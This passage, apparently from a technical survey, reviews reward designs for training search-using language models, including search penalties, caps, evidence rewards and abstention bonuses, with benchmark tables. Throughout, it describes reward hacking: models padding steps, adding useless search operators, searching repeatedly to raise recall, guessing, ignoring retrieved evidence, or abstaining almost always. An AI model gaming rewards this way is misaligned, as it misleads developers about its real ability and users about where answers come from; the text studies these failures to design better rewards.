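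He and colleagues also trained a version that could submit only one answer. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 67.3%, compared with 70.9% for the version trained with multiple submissions, and it made slightly fewer tool calls. Every model had just one submission in testing, so the higher accuracy did not come from extra attempts at the test questions.

### Comparing rollouts with and without search

Each of these rules has to guess whether a question needed a search. Tang and colleagues test this directly in SAAS. For every training question, the current model produces eight rollouts, four without access to the search engine and four with it. The program then sorts the question into one of three categories:

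- If at least two of the four rollouts without search are correct, the question needs no search.
- If none of them is correct but at least one rollout with search is, the question needs a search.
- In all other cases the program makes no judgment.

For a rollout with $N$ searches, the search term is

$$R_{\text{search}}=\begin{cases}-0.05\,N & \text{if the question needs no search}\\ -0.05\,\max(0,\,N-N_{\min}) & \text{if it needs a search}\\ 0 & \text{if there is no judgment}\end{cases}$$

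where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in a correct rollout for that question. The total reward is F1 plus this term, but the term counts only if F1 is exactly 1. A wrong answer therefore costs the same however much the model searched. Rollouts can contain at most five searches, so the total deduction never exceeds 0.25.

The program calculates advantages separately for the four rollouts with search and the four without. On a hard question, the rollouts without search would mostly be wrong and would lower a baseline shared by all eight.

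Training first rewards F1 alone and adds the search term only when the model's score on validation questions stops improving. In the 3B run, the average number of searches then fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0. F1 dipped slightly and then remained stable, whereas training with a fixed penalty led to collapse.

The table compares SAAS with other methods on Qwen2.5 instruct models. GPT-4 judges whether answers are correct, and accuracy is averaged over the seven benchmarks. The first row is ordinary GRPO with F1 as the only reward. HiPRAG rewards individual search steps.

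| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with F1 | 46.5% | 2.26 | 50.2% | 2.94 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

SAAS was more accurate than Search-R1 at both sizes and searched less. At 7B, it was 1.1 points less accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. The plain GRPO model is the fairest comparison, because the other systems use different training recipes. SAAS was slightly less accurate than plain GRPO at both sizes and on a newer 4B model (52.8% against 53.6%), although Tang and colleagues say that it reduces over-search without compromising accuracy.

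That loss may still be a good trade. The three models lost between 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points of accuracy per search saved. Under the break-even rule, a search has to add five points to justify a penalty of 0.05, so the average search that SAAS removed did not add enough accuracy to justify its penalty.

Accuracy fell by more than the average on some benchmarks. The 7B model's accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points on the three single-hop benchmarks, but fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, its searches per question dropped from about three to just under one, although each question needs facts from two articles. The other models did not show the same pattern. The 3B model lost the most accuracy on NQ, and the 4B model gained 3.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

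SAAS also did not remove all over-search. The 7B model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory, down from 100%, and redundant searches fell from 15.4% to 6.3%.

Tang and colleagues then changed parts of the method on the 3B model:

| Version | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Search term from the start of training | 40.9% | 0.95 |
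| Categories fixed using the untrained model | 42.8% | 1.07 |
| One correct answer without search is enough | 43.1% | 1.05 |

Adding the reward's search term too early did the most damage, even though the term applied only to fully correct answers. That restriction alone was therefore not enough to protect a model that had not yet learned to search well.

Fixing the categories in advance also hurt. This is consistent with a separate training run in the same paper, where the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so labels assigned before training would soon be out of date. *AutoSearch* (2026) similarly criticises earlier penalties for ignoring how the right number of searches varies with the question and the model. This criticism applies better to a fixed penalty than to OTC, whose target comes from the current model's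 rollouts.

The threshold of two correct answers is meant to filter out lucky guesses, but some still pass. If a model guesses correctly 25% of the time, at least one of four guesses is right in 68% of cases, and at least two are right in 26%. If it answers a yes/no question at random, at least two of four answers are right 69% of the time, so SAAS would usually treat the question as one that needs no search. Requiring three or four correct answers should reduce this problem, but accuracy was also lower with those settings, at 43.7% and 43.0%. The differences could be partly due to chance, because each version appears to have been run only once.

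Some developers try to reduce the need for searches as well as their number. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes R1-Searcher++, which combines a penalty within each group with a module that rewrites retrieved facts as examples for the model to memorise. The model can then answer related questions without searching. This works better for stable facts, since memorised facts can go out of date.

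### Hard limits on the number of searches

A search penalty lowers the reward with each search, whereas a cap forbids searches beyond a fixed number and leaves the reward unchanged below it. When the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, a cap therefore doesn't give higher rewards to those that searched less. It also cannot teach a model to skip an unnecessary first search. Its main purpose is to limit the computation and context that one rollout can use.

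A cap can also leave a model with too few searches to answer a question. Search-R1's limit of four actions allows only three searches, so on a four-hop MuSiQue question the model cannot search for each hop separately. It can succeed only if one search returns two of the facts or if it recalls a missing fact from memory. During training, a rollout that uses its whole budget on searches gets no reward, while one that stops early and guesses sometimes does. A cap that is too low can therefore teach a model to answer too soon, even though the reward has no penalty for searching.

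Verma encountered this problem with a 4B search agent that performed badly on multi-hop questions. He first attributed this to the model, then found that it was running out of turns before it could finish. Raising the cap to four turns increased its accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points. He concludes that the model already had the ability but the cap had been blocking it. Training continued under the new cap, so some learning may have contributed, although his comparison uses the same training step. Few of the reward changes described above had an effect this large.

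Limits vary widely. SAAS allows five searches, Song and colleagues allow eight, and *WebSeer* allows up to 30 turns. A developer can check whether a limit is too tight by recording how many rollouts reach it and whether accuracy rises when the same model has more turns. If many rollouts reach the limit with useful queries still to make, the model needs a higher limit. If they reach it by repeating searches for evidence they already have, it is more likely to help to add a search penalty that applies only to correct answers, after the model has learned to search.

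## Rewards for the evidence a search finds

Penalties and limits affect how often a model searches, but an answer reward gives little information about what each search found. GRPO reinforces or discourages a query based on whether the final answer is right, regardless of whether the query was useful. Some developers therefore reward the evidence as well as the answer.

These rewards give three kinds of credit. Retrieval credit depends on whether the search engine returned relevant text, progress credit on whether a step brought the model closer to the answer, and support credit on whether the retrieved text supports the answer. A rollout can earn one kind without the others, as the fragrance question shows. For that question, a passage counts as relevant if it contains the reference answer, "McComb, Mississippi".

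| Rollout | Retrieval | Progress | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the singer, then her birthplace, and answers McComb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds the singer, then her birthplace, but answers Houston | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finds the singer, then recalls McComb from memory | No | Yes | No |
| Guesses McComb, then finds only a passage on the town's location | Yes | No | No |

### A bonus when the passages contain the answer

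In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues tested a simple form of retrieval credit. They started from the four-case format rule and changed only the reward for a wrong answer in the correct format:

$$R=\begin{cases}\lambda+\lambda_r & \text{if the retrieved passages contain the reference answer}\\ \lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The format weight is $\lambda$, and the retrieval weight is $\lambda_r = 0.1$. The program checks for the reference answer by substring match, so the training data need no extra labels. The table shows the base models' average exact match over the seven benchmarks.

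| Model | Algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 | −0.049 |
| 3B | GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 | +0.003 |
| 7B | PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 | −0.015 |
| 7B | GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 | −0.010 |

The 3B model trained with PPO got worse on all seven benchmarks. The other three changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, and each condition appears to have had only one run. When Jin and colleagues increased $\lambda_r$ for the 7B model trained with PPO, its final score fell further. The experiment is good evidence that this bonus doesn't help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

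They suggest that the model already learns to write good queries from the answer reward, because finding the right passage makes a correct answer more likely. In another experiment that supports this, they trained the 7B model with several search engines, apparently using exact match as the only reward. When the engine returned random passages, the model soon stopped searching. The model's average score was 0.241 with random passages, 0.352 with a keyword-based engine and 0.430 with E5.

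The design of the bonus may also be at fault, because only wrong answers receive it. At $\lambda=0.2$, a model that has found the reference answer would earn 0.8 more for a correct answer than for a wrong one without the bonus. The bonus cuts this difference to 0.7, which slightly weakens the incentive to read the passage carefully. The bonus also applies to the whole rollout, so in a group of wrong answers GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer along with the query that earned the bonus. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest drop came with PPO.

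A model can also easily satisfy a substring match without finding evidence. A model that suspects the answer is a French city could search for "Paris Lyon Marseille" and would probably retrieve passages containing all three names. If one of them is the reference answer, the model gets the bonus even if the passages are irrelevant to the question. Jin and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

### Rewards for finding labelled documents

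Some multi-hop datasets list the documents that support each answer, which allows a stricter test of relevance. In DynaSearcher, Hao and colleagues reward recall, the share of these documents that the model retrieved:

$$R_{\text{gain}}=0.5\,\left(\frac{\text{supporting documents found}}{\text{supporting documents listed}}-P\right)$$

$P$ is the penalty for making more searches than the question has hops. The program identifies relevant text by its title or by embedding similarity, so a passage that merely mentions a guessed answer would usually not count as relevant.

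Correct and incorrect rollouts both earn this reward. On a two-hop question, a model that finds both documents in two searches earns 1.5 if its answer is fully correct and 0.6 if it is completely wrong but well formed. The difference is 0.9, the same as without the recall term, so adding the term leaves the incentive to use the evidence unchanged.

Another search can raise recall but never lower it, so a model can increase its reward by searching repeatedly, whether or not it needs the documents. Hao and colleagues added the penalty to prevent this kind of reward hacking, but their ablation does not separate the penalty's effect from that of recall.

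A more detailed design, tested with PPO, gives each search its own reward. The program compares the passages from search $t$ with each of the $n$ supporting documents and pays for any improvement on the best match so far:

$$r_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_{i,t}-m_{i,t-1},\,0)\;-\;P_t$$

In this formula, $c_{i,t}$ is the highest similarity between document $i$ and a passage from the current search, $m_{i,t-1}$ is the highest from earlier searches, and $P_t$ is the share of the current passages that the model has already retrieved. The similarity depends on shared words, and rarer words count more. Because only improvements count, the total gain over a rollout cannot exceed 1, however often the model searches.

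Suppose the first search matches two supporting documents with similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, for a gain of 0.45. A second search raises the second document's similarity from 0.1 to 0.7, for a gain of 0.30. If one of the three passages it returns is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33 and its reward is −0.03. The penalty can discourage a useful search because the engine also returned a passage the agent had already seen.

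The program puts the reward for each search on the last token of that search and the reward for the answer on the last token of the rollout. PPO can then reinforce a good query without reinforcing a later wrong answer. A separate term rewards queries for sharing words with reference queries, which GPT-4o wrote for the sub-questions in MuSiQue. The training set contains about 19,000 questions.

The table shows how removing parts of this reward affects a 7B base model. Each figure is the mean exact match across HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

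| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All terms | 0.362 |
| Without the reference-query term | 0.357 |
| Without the document gain | 0.340 |
| Without both step terms | 0.324 |
| PPO with answer F1 alone | 0.322 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 0.315 |

The full reward scored 0.040 above the answer reward alone, but the benefit vanished without the repetition penalty. This would be expected if the model had started retrieving the same text repeatedly. The 3B results do not fit this explanation, because the document gain alone raised the average from 0.180 to 0.298 and adding the penalty raised it only to 0.300.

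The large improvement at 3B may also have a simpler cause. On the same four benchmarks, Jin and colleagues raised their 3B base model's score from 0.17 to 0.31 by adding just a format reward, so several kinds of extra reward may help a small base model learn to search more than once. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different training questions.

More direct evidence that the step rewards improved the queries comes from MuSiQue, where 68% of the 7B model's searches were effective at finding the target documents, compared with 45% for Search-R1. The 7B model also made fewer searches. However, the test used the document collection built for that model's training, which gave it an advantage. Without the step rewards, rewarding overlap with reference queries made learning faster at first but could lead to incoherent responses and collapse.

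### Selecting evidence as well as finding it

A model can retrieve a relevant document and then ignore it. Harness-1, the agent that collects documents for another model, has a reward that separates these two abilities. Jiang and colleagues reward the agent for relevant documents it retrieves at any point, and separately for those it keeps in its final set of at most 30. They score the final set with

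$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of selected documents that are relevant and $R$ is the share of relevant documents that the agent selected. This gives recall more weight than precision but still discourages keeping everything. If four documents are relevant, a set of 30 that includes all four scores 0.43, while a set of five that includes three of them scores 0.71.

The agent receives an extra penalty when it retrieves a document containing the answer but leaves that document out of its final set. It receives a reward of −0.2 if the final set is empty. Computing the reward requires labelled documents. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 3,453 questions about company filings.

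The table compares the trained agent with the untrained model it was built from, averaged over eight retrieval benchmarks.

| Model | Recall over all retrieved documents | Recall of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 20B model | 0.590 | 0.262 |
| Harness-1 | 0.807 | 0.730 |

The untrained model found more than half of the relevant documents but kept only about a quarter. Harness-1 improved much more at selecting documents than at finding them. Its recorded examples, its tools and the program around it also contributed, so the reward alone does not explain this improvement. But the comparison shows that a reward for retrieval alone would ignore a large loss, the relevant documents that the model finds but does not keep.

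The reward for finding documents still encourages extra searching. Without the tool-variety bonus described earlier, the agent neglected selection, even though a good final set of documents already increased the reward.

### Checking each step with a model

*HiPRAG* uses a language model to judge the individual steps of a rollout, so it needs no labelled documents. The policy has to divide its work into steps that either search or rely on memory.

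For a search step, the program gives the query to the policy as a separate question, without the passages. An external model then compares the reply with the conclusion the policy reached after searching. If they mean the same thing, the step counts as over-search. For a step without a search, an external model checks the facts and the reasoning, and an error counts as under-search. The reward is

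$$R=(1-\lambda_f)A+\lambda_f F+\lambda_p\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

where $A$ and $F$ are 1 if the answer and the format are correct, and $N_{\text{good}}/N$ is the share of steps with neither fault. A rollout gets the step bonus only if both its answer and its format are correct, so the bonus never makes a wrong answer more attractive.

HiPRAG reduced the over-search rate to 2.3%, compared with more than 27% for earlier systems. The evaluation uses the same kind of check as the reward, so part of this reduction may come from the model learning to pass the check. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, HiPRAG searched less than plain GRPO but was also less accurate.

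The check tests whether a search was necessary, not whether it found good evidence. Suppose a misleading passage leads the model to a wrong intermediate answer when it would have answered correctly from memory. The answers with and without the search differ, so the search counts as good. The correctness gate limits this problem, because such an error usually makes the final answer wrong too.

Using a share of steps also lets the model raise its score by padding. A rollout with one good search and one unnecessary search has a share of 0.5. If the model adds three obvious but true statements as separate steps, the share rises to 0.8, though the searching is no better. The published results do not report any such padding, but a developer could watch for it by recording the number of steps.

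Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, use a model to judge searches of the live web. Their system, WebFilter, encourages queries with search operators, such as one that restricts results to a particular website. For a well-formed rollout, the main reward is

$$R=0.4\,z+0.2\,c+0.4\,F_1$$

where a model judge sets $z$ to 1 if the answer is correct and $c$ to 1 if the operators helped the search. If this sum is 0 but at least one query contained an operator, the rollout earns 0.1. A format error earns −1. The method needs only questions and reference answers, and it uses a 30B model as the judge.

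Dai and colleagues trained a 7B model with GRPO and added the two parts one after the other. The scores are F1, and the average is over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Average | Bamboogle | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 52.0 | 64.9 | 49.4 |
| Operator bonus | 53.3 | 64.6 | 50.6 |
| Operator bonus and judge | 55.1 | 73.1 | 55.1 |

The operator bonus raised operator use from under 10% to over 75% but improved the average score by only 1.3 points. Adding the judge improved it by another 1.8 points, mostly from Bamboogle and HotpotQA, while scores on NQ and TriviaQA fell slightly. The judge introduced assessments of the answer's correctness and the operators' usefulness at the same time, with twice as much weight on correctness, so this second improvement could come mainly from a better answer reward.

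The 0.1 bonus is the easiest part to exploit, because the model can attach an operator to every query. In an illustration by Dai and colleagues, a model searches Chinese government websites for the location of the Eiffel Tower, finds nothing, answers "Roma" and still earns 0.1. With GRPO, that could be the highest reward in a group of wrong answers. Restricting a search can also hide the evidence. In one of their successful examples, the model found the answer only after it removed a restriction to Wikipedia.

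### Rewarding information gain

Progress credit can also come from the probability that a model assigns to the reference answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, measure this probability before and after each turn, which consists of reasoning, a query and the retrieved text. For a reference answer $a$, the reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y_{\le t})-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y_{\le t-1})$$

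where $y_{\le t}$ is the rollout up to the end of that turn. Both terms are averages over the tokens in the answer. The program treats the result as a fixed number, so training does not directly adjust the probabilities used to calculate it.

In the fragrance example, suppose the log-probability rises from −3.0 to −1.5 when the model finds the singer, rises to −0.1 when it finds her birthplace, and stays there after the third search. The gains are 1.5, 1.4 and 0. The first search gets credit even though its passage does not contain the answer, whereas a substring test would give it none. The third search is redundant and gets no credit.

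This method needs only a question and its reference answer, and it provides a signal even when every final answer in a group is wrong. To save computation, Wang and colleagues put several copies of the reference answer at the end of the rollout and restrict what each copy can attend to. One pass through the model then gives the reference answer's probability after every turn.

They normalise the information gains and the answer rewards separately within each group. Each turn receives its own normalised reward plus a discounted sum of the later ones, so a good search can have a positive value even when the answer after it is wrong and has a negative value. They report higher accuracy than systems trained with answer rewards or other step rewards, and say that their method learns more from the same training data, especially with small models.

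As a side effect, normalisation makes a rollout's total reward depend on the number of searches. Without normalisation or discounting, the gains would add up to the total change in log-probability, however many searches the rollout took. Normalisation subtracts the group's mean gain from every turn, so if the mean is positive, each extra search carries an implicit penalty. If the mean is negative because most searches in the group lower the probability of the reference answer, a search that changes nothing gets a positive reward, which can encourage unnecessary searches.

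Information gain also does not separate progress due to a passage from progress due to memory. If the model correctly recalls the singer's birthplace while reasoning, the probability of the reference answer rises before any search. Random guessing is less attractive, because a wrong guess can sharply lower the log-probability of the reference answer. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and stating one raises its probability to 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for the other. Guessing then lowers the average log-probability of the reference answer from −0.69 to −1.52. A program could reward retrieval alone by measuring the probability immediately before and after the passages.

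Other projects differ in which model supplies the probability and how they use it:

- *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) also uses the policy's own probabilities.
- *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen reference model and puts each gain on the last token of its turn, without adding rewards from later turns.
- Xie et al., in *TIPS*, use a teacher model.
- *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to choose which partial rollouts to continue.

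A frozen model gives a more stable measure because the same text receives the same score throughout training. The policy's own probabilities change as it learns, but they better reflect what the current policy can do with the evidence.

The *TIPS* reward uses potential-based shaping, which assigns a value to each point in a rollout and rewards the change in that value. In its standard form, shaping does not change which policy is best, because the added rewards sum to the same total for every rollout from the same starting point. A policy would therefore gain no extra reward by retrieving pointless text, although training may still not find the best policy. For a 7B instruct model, Xie et al. report 11.8% higher average exact match and 13.6% higher F1 than with PPO.

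### Why the results differ

The designs differ in several ways that could explain why Jin and colleagues saw no benefit while other teams did. Harness-1 is missing from the table because it does not write an answer.

| Reward | How the program judges the evidence | What receives the credit | Wrong answers eligible? | Correct answers eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer in passages | String match | Whole rollout | Yes | No |
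| Document recall | Title or embedding | Whole rollout | Yes | Yes |
| Gain in document similarity | Shared words | Each search | Yes | Yes |
| HiPRAG's step check | Model | Whole rollout | No | Yes |
| WebFilter's operator check | Pattern and model | Whole rollout | Yes | Yes |
| Information gain | Answer probability | Each turn | Yes | Yes |

Only Jin and colleagues withhold the bonus when the answer is correct. Their test of relevance is also one of the least precise, and their bonus applies to the whole rollout, so it rewards a bad answer along with the good query that came before it. The more successful designs often also used labelled documents, different training questions or other new reward terms, so the published comparisons do not show which difference matters most. A direct test would keep Jin and colleagues' setup but extend the bonus to rollouts with correct answers, and then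 apply it only to the query that found the passage.

### Answers supported by the evidence

None of these rewards directly measures whether the final answer follows from the retrieved text. A model can find the right document but answer from memory, and still earn both the answer and retrieval rewards. This is a failure if the developer wants answers that users can verify, even when the answer is correct.

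The simplest test of support is whether a correct answer also appears in the passages. A model can pass it by guessing first and then searching for the guess, as in the last row of the opening table. A model judge could instead read the question, answer and passages and decide whether the passages establish the answer. This is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, and the judge may fill gaps in the evidence with its own knowledge.

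Another option is to give a second model only the question and the passages the agent cites. If the second model reaches the reference answer, the evidence is probably sufficient. But the second model might have known the answer already, so the program should compare this result with the same model's attempt without the passages.

A support reward based on shared words would encourage the model to copy, because an answer would appear better supported the more text it copied from a passage. An answer score that tolerates extra words makes this worse. Hao and colleagues use substring match for answers less than three times as long as the reference and F1 for longer ones. With a two-word reference, an answer of up to five words is still scored by substring match, so the model can copy two full names from the passages and earn full credit if either is right. Exact match prevents this for short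 answers. Long reports need a different safeguard, such as DR Tulu's negative criteria against copying.

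## Answering from guesses instead of searching

An agent can answer correctly without relying on search results. It may skip the search and either recall the answer or guess. It may also search and then give the answer it would have given anyway. A reward for correct answers is the same in all these cases.

Recalling and guessing differ in degree. A model that answers a question correctly in 99% of attempts is recalling the answer, and one that succeeds in 10% is guessing, but many questions fall in between.

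### Which of these behaviours are faults

Suppose a user asks who coaches a football club. The model's training data name one coach, but the club may have replaced him since.

| Behaviour | Same coach | New coach |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the coach without searching | Correct | Outdated |
| Guesses a name without searching | Correct only by luck | Correct only by luck |
| Searches but answers from memory | Correct | Outdated, despite the evidence |
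| Searches and uses the passages | Correct | Correct |

If the club has kept its coach, every behaviour in the table can produce the same answer and earn the same reward. The reward can distinguish between them only if the club has changed its coach.

Recall is acceptable when the fact cannot change, such as the year a war ended. Recalling the name of the club's coach is a fault even if the answer is right, because the model cannot determine from memory whether the club has changed coaches. Guessing is a fault unless the model labels the answer as a guess. Ignoring the evidence is usually the most misleading, because a user who sees that the model searched will assume the answer came from the results. It is justified only when the passages are wrong or irrelevant and there is good reason to trust the model's memory.

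*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that have changed. On sports facts, 53 of 262 answers (20.2%) from the open models were outdated when the models relied only on the short snippets in the search results, compared with 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. Some of the outdated answers may have come from outdated snippets rather than memory. The models also chose which pages to open, so the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

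The common training setup does little to teach a model to notice such changes. Its search engine uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and many of the reference answers are about as old. A newer model may have learned a more recent fact than the passages contain, in which case the reward would favour the older answer.

### Why guessing earns reward

Under exact match and F1, a guess never earns less than abstaining. More generally, suppose that a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and abstaining earns $r$. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average by answering, so answering pays only if

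$$p>\frac{r+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The usual rewards give nothing for abstaining and subtract nothing for a wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile at any chance of success. If a correct answer earns 1, a developer could make abstaining the better choice below a 50% chance of success by rewarding it with 0.5 or by subtracting 1 for a wrong answer.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a version of the same model that Chen and colleagues had trained with an answer reward. The prompt told both models to say "I don't know" if they could not solve the question. Training raised accuracy from 41.25% to 51.25% but cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 18.75% to 3.65%. Precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, rose only from 50.76% to 53.24%. The test had 80 questions, so refusals fell from 15 to about three. *EchoSpec* found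 a larger fall on questions with deleted evidence, which supports the same conclusion more strongly.

Questions the model can answer from memory create a different incentive, because it can earn the full reward without searching. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar questions right from memory and 88% after searching, because passages sometimes mislead it. On unfamiliar questions, it gets 10% right from memory and 50% after searching. If it cannot tell the two kinds apart, always searching earns more than always answering from memory unless over 95% of the training questions are familiar.

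Familiar questions alone therefore give a model little incentive to stop searching. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models rewarded only for their answers search for almost everything. The incentive to stop grows when each search is penalized, as in their run with a fixed search penalty, which collapsed, or when searches rarely succeed.

### Training with a useless search engine

Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with different search engines, and their experiment shows how search quality changes this incentive. The engines included one that returned random passages, the keyword-based BM25, and E5 with either fast approximate search or exact search. The table gives exact match for each trained agent.

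| Benchmark | Random passages | BM25 | E5, approximate | E5, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.237 | 0.341 | 0.468 | 0.481 |
| TriviaQA | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | 0.177 | 0.322 | 0.366 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | 0.217 | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.433 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.269 | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | 0.058 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.196 |
| Bamboogle | 0.234 | 0.280 | 0.400 | 0.424 |
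| Average | 0.241 | 0.352 | 0.379 | 0.430 |

The agent that stopped searching ended up answering from memory. Its average score was close to the 0.276 that *Search-R1* reports for the same base model trained without a search engine, but was still 56% of the average for the agent trained with exact E5. This share was 77% on TriviaQA, 39% on PopQA and 30% on MuSiQue, so a good TriviaQA score is particularly weak evidence that an agent can search.

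The agent is right to give up on a useless search engine, but it should also stop answering questions it cannot answer reliably, and an exact-match reward gives it no reason to stop.

With BM25, the agent gradually searched more often. Jin and colleagues think it needed several refined queries to make up for poor results. With E5, it made a moderate number of calls, so better search does not simply lead to more searching. An agent has the most reason to search again when its last search failed but the next one might succeed.

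They also tested trained agents with a different search engine. The agent trained with BM25 scored 0.280 on Bamboogle when it used BM25 and 0.496 when it used Google. They did not try this with the agent trained on random passages. It would probably not recover without more training, because an agent that never searches never receives the better results. Timeouts and empty results during training could also teach an agent not to search, so developers should log failed searches.

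### Paying for "I don't know"

BAPO (Liu et al.) trains with GRPO and adds a reward for abstaining. The answer reward is F1, or −1 for a format error. If no rollout in the group has an answer reward above 0, each "I don't know" response earns an extra 0.5, because the group's failure is taken as a sign that the question is beyond the model's ability.

The paper describes F1 as character-level. A character-level F1 would almost disable the bonus, because most wrong answers share a few letters with the reference and would score above 0. But the model did learn to abstain more often, so the program probably compares words or uses a stricter test.

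Rewarding abstention only when all the other rollouts in the group are wrong makes abstaining less attractive than a fixed reward would. Suppose a group has eight rollouts, the other seven all attempt an answer, and each answer is right with probability $p$. Abstaining earns 0.5 only if all seven are wrong, so its expected reward is $0.5(1-p)^7$. This exceeds the expected reward for answering, $p$, only when $p$ is below about 15%. With an unconditional reward of 0.5, the threshold would be 50%.

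However, the threshold rises as the model abstains more. If the other seven rollouts all say "I don't know", abstaining is certain to earn 0.5, and answering is the better choice only when $p$ is above 50%. Abstaining often early in training can therefore strengthen the model's incentive to abstain.

Liu and colleagues saw this kind of overuse when they paid the bonus from the start. The model said "I don't know" instead of attempting hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than with the answer reward alone. They added two conditions that switch the bonus off:

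- Early in training, the bonus is off unless the share of "I don't know" answers falls below 5%. This stage ends when the validation score has stopped improving for five steps in a row.
- After that, the bonus is off for any question on which the group gives many different answers, meaning at least four among eight rollouts.

In the later stage, the program also resamples a group up to twice if it contains neither a correct answer nor an "I don't know".

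The second condition is debatable. Liu and colleagues treat varied answers as a sign that the model is still exploring, but a model also gives varied answers when it is guessing, so the rule withholds the bonus from many of the questions where abstaining would be most appropriate. It gives the bonus mainly when the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, which may help correct false memories.

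The models trained on 5,000 multi-hop questions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table compares the 7B model trained with BAPO to the same model trained with GRPO on the answer reward alone. The last column can be calculated from accuracy and precision. The GRPO model never abstained, so its precision equals its accuracy.

| Benchmark | GRPO accuracy | BAPO accuracy | BAPO precision | BAPO "I don't know" |
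|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 58.0% | 66.6% | 12.9% |
| MuSiQue | 29.5% | 29.5% | 38.8% | 24.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.5% | 57.0% | 64.1% | 11.1% |
| Bamboogle | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.5% | 6.3% |
| Average | 51.7% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 13.6% |

BAPO lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and raised precision by 6.1 points, which Liu and colleagues report as relative changes of 2.2% and 11.8%. The share of wrong answers fell from about 48% to 36%. Their reliability score rose by 5.0 points, or 9.7%. The score simplifies to accuracy × (1 + the share of abstentions), so a model can't raise it by abstaining at random.

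Prompting alone can provide part of the gain. Before any reinforcement learning, instructing the 7B model to say "I don't know" raised its average precision from 41.2% to 47.1% but lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points. But the model does not learn to solve more questions from an instruction, and training on the answer reward alone removed the instruction's effect.

The results at other model sizes were similar. Accuracy fell from 45.1% to 44.8% at 3B and from 56.6% to 54.0% at 14B, while precision was 52.9% at 3B and 65.7% at 14B. In the 14B run, "I don't know" fell from 20% to 5% of answers over the first 60 steps and later rose above 25%, as intended.

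Removing parts of the method from the 3B model shows how much the conditions matter:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| Bonus stays on when answers vary | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Neither switch-off condition | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Fixed 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |

The early switch-off accounted for most of the effect. The 53.1% in the last row is roughly what the fixed reward favors, since the model would be right less than half the time on many of these questions. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it could equally be a correct response to a badly chosen reward.

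The GRPO model failed on 74.7% of the questions that the 3B BAPO model declined, and on 76.7% at both 7B and 14B. In the main tests, the GRPO models were wrong on 55%, 48% and 43% of all questions at 3B, 7B and 14B, so BAPO chose which questions to decline much better than chance. Still, about a quarter of its abstentions were on questions that the GRPO model answered correctly.

### Why a tiny reward for abstaining can take over

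When a GRPO group has no correct answer, the size of the abstention reward matters little, as with small format and search bonuses. If one of eight well-formed rollouts ends in "I don't know" and the other seven end in wrong answers, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 0.5 or 0.05.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a fixed reward for abstaining while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They ran this training both on the original model and on a version first fine-tuned on 5,000 recorded searches. The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

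| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy, no fine-tuning | Abstained | Accuracy, after fine-tuning | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.40 | Not reported | Not reported | 46.9% | 33.8% |
| 0.80 | Not reported | Not reported | 42.6% | 44.1% |

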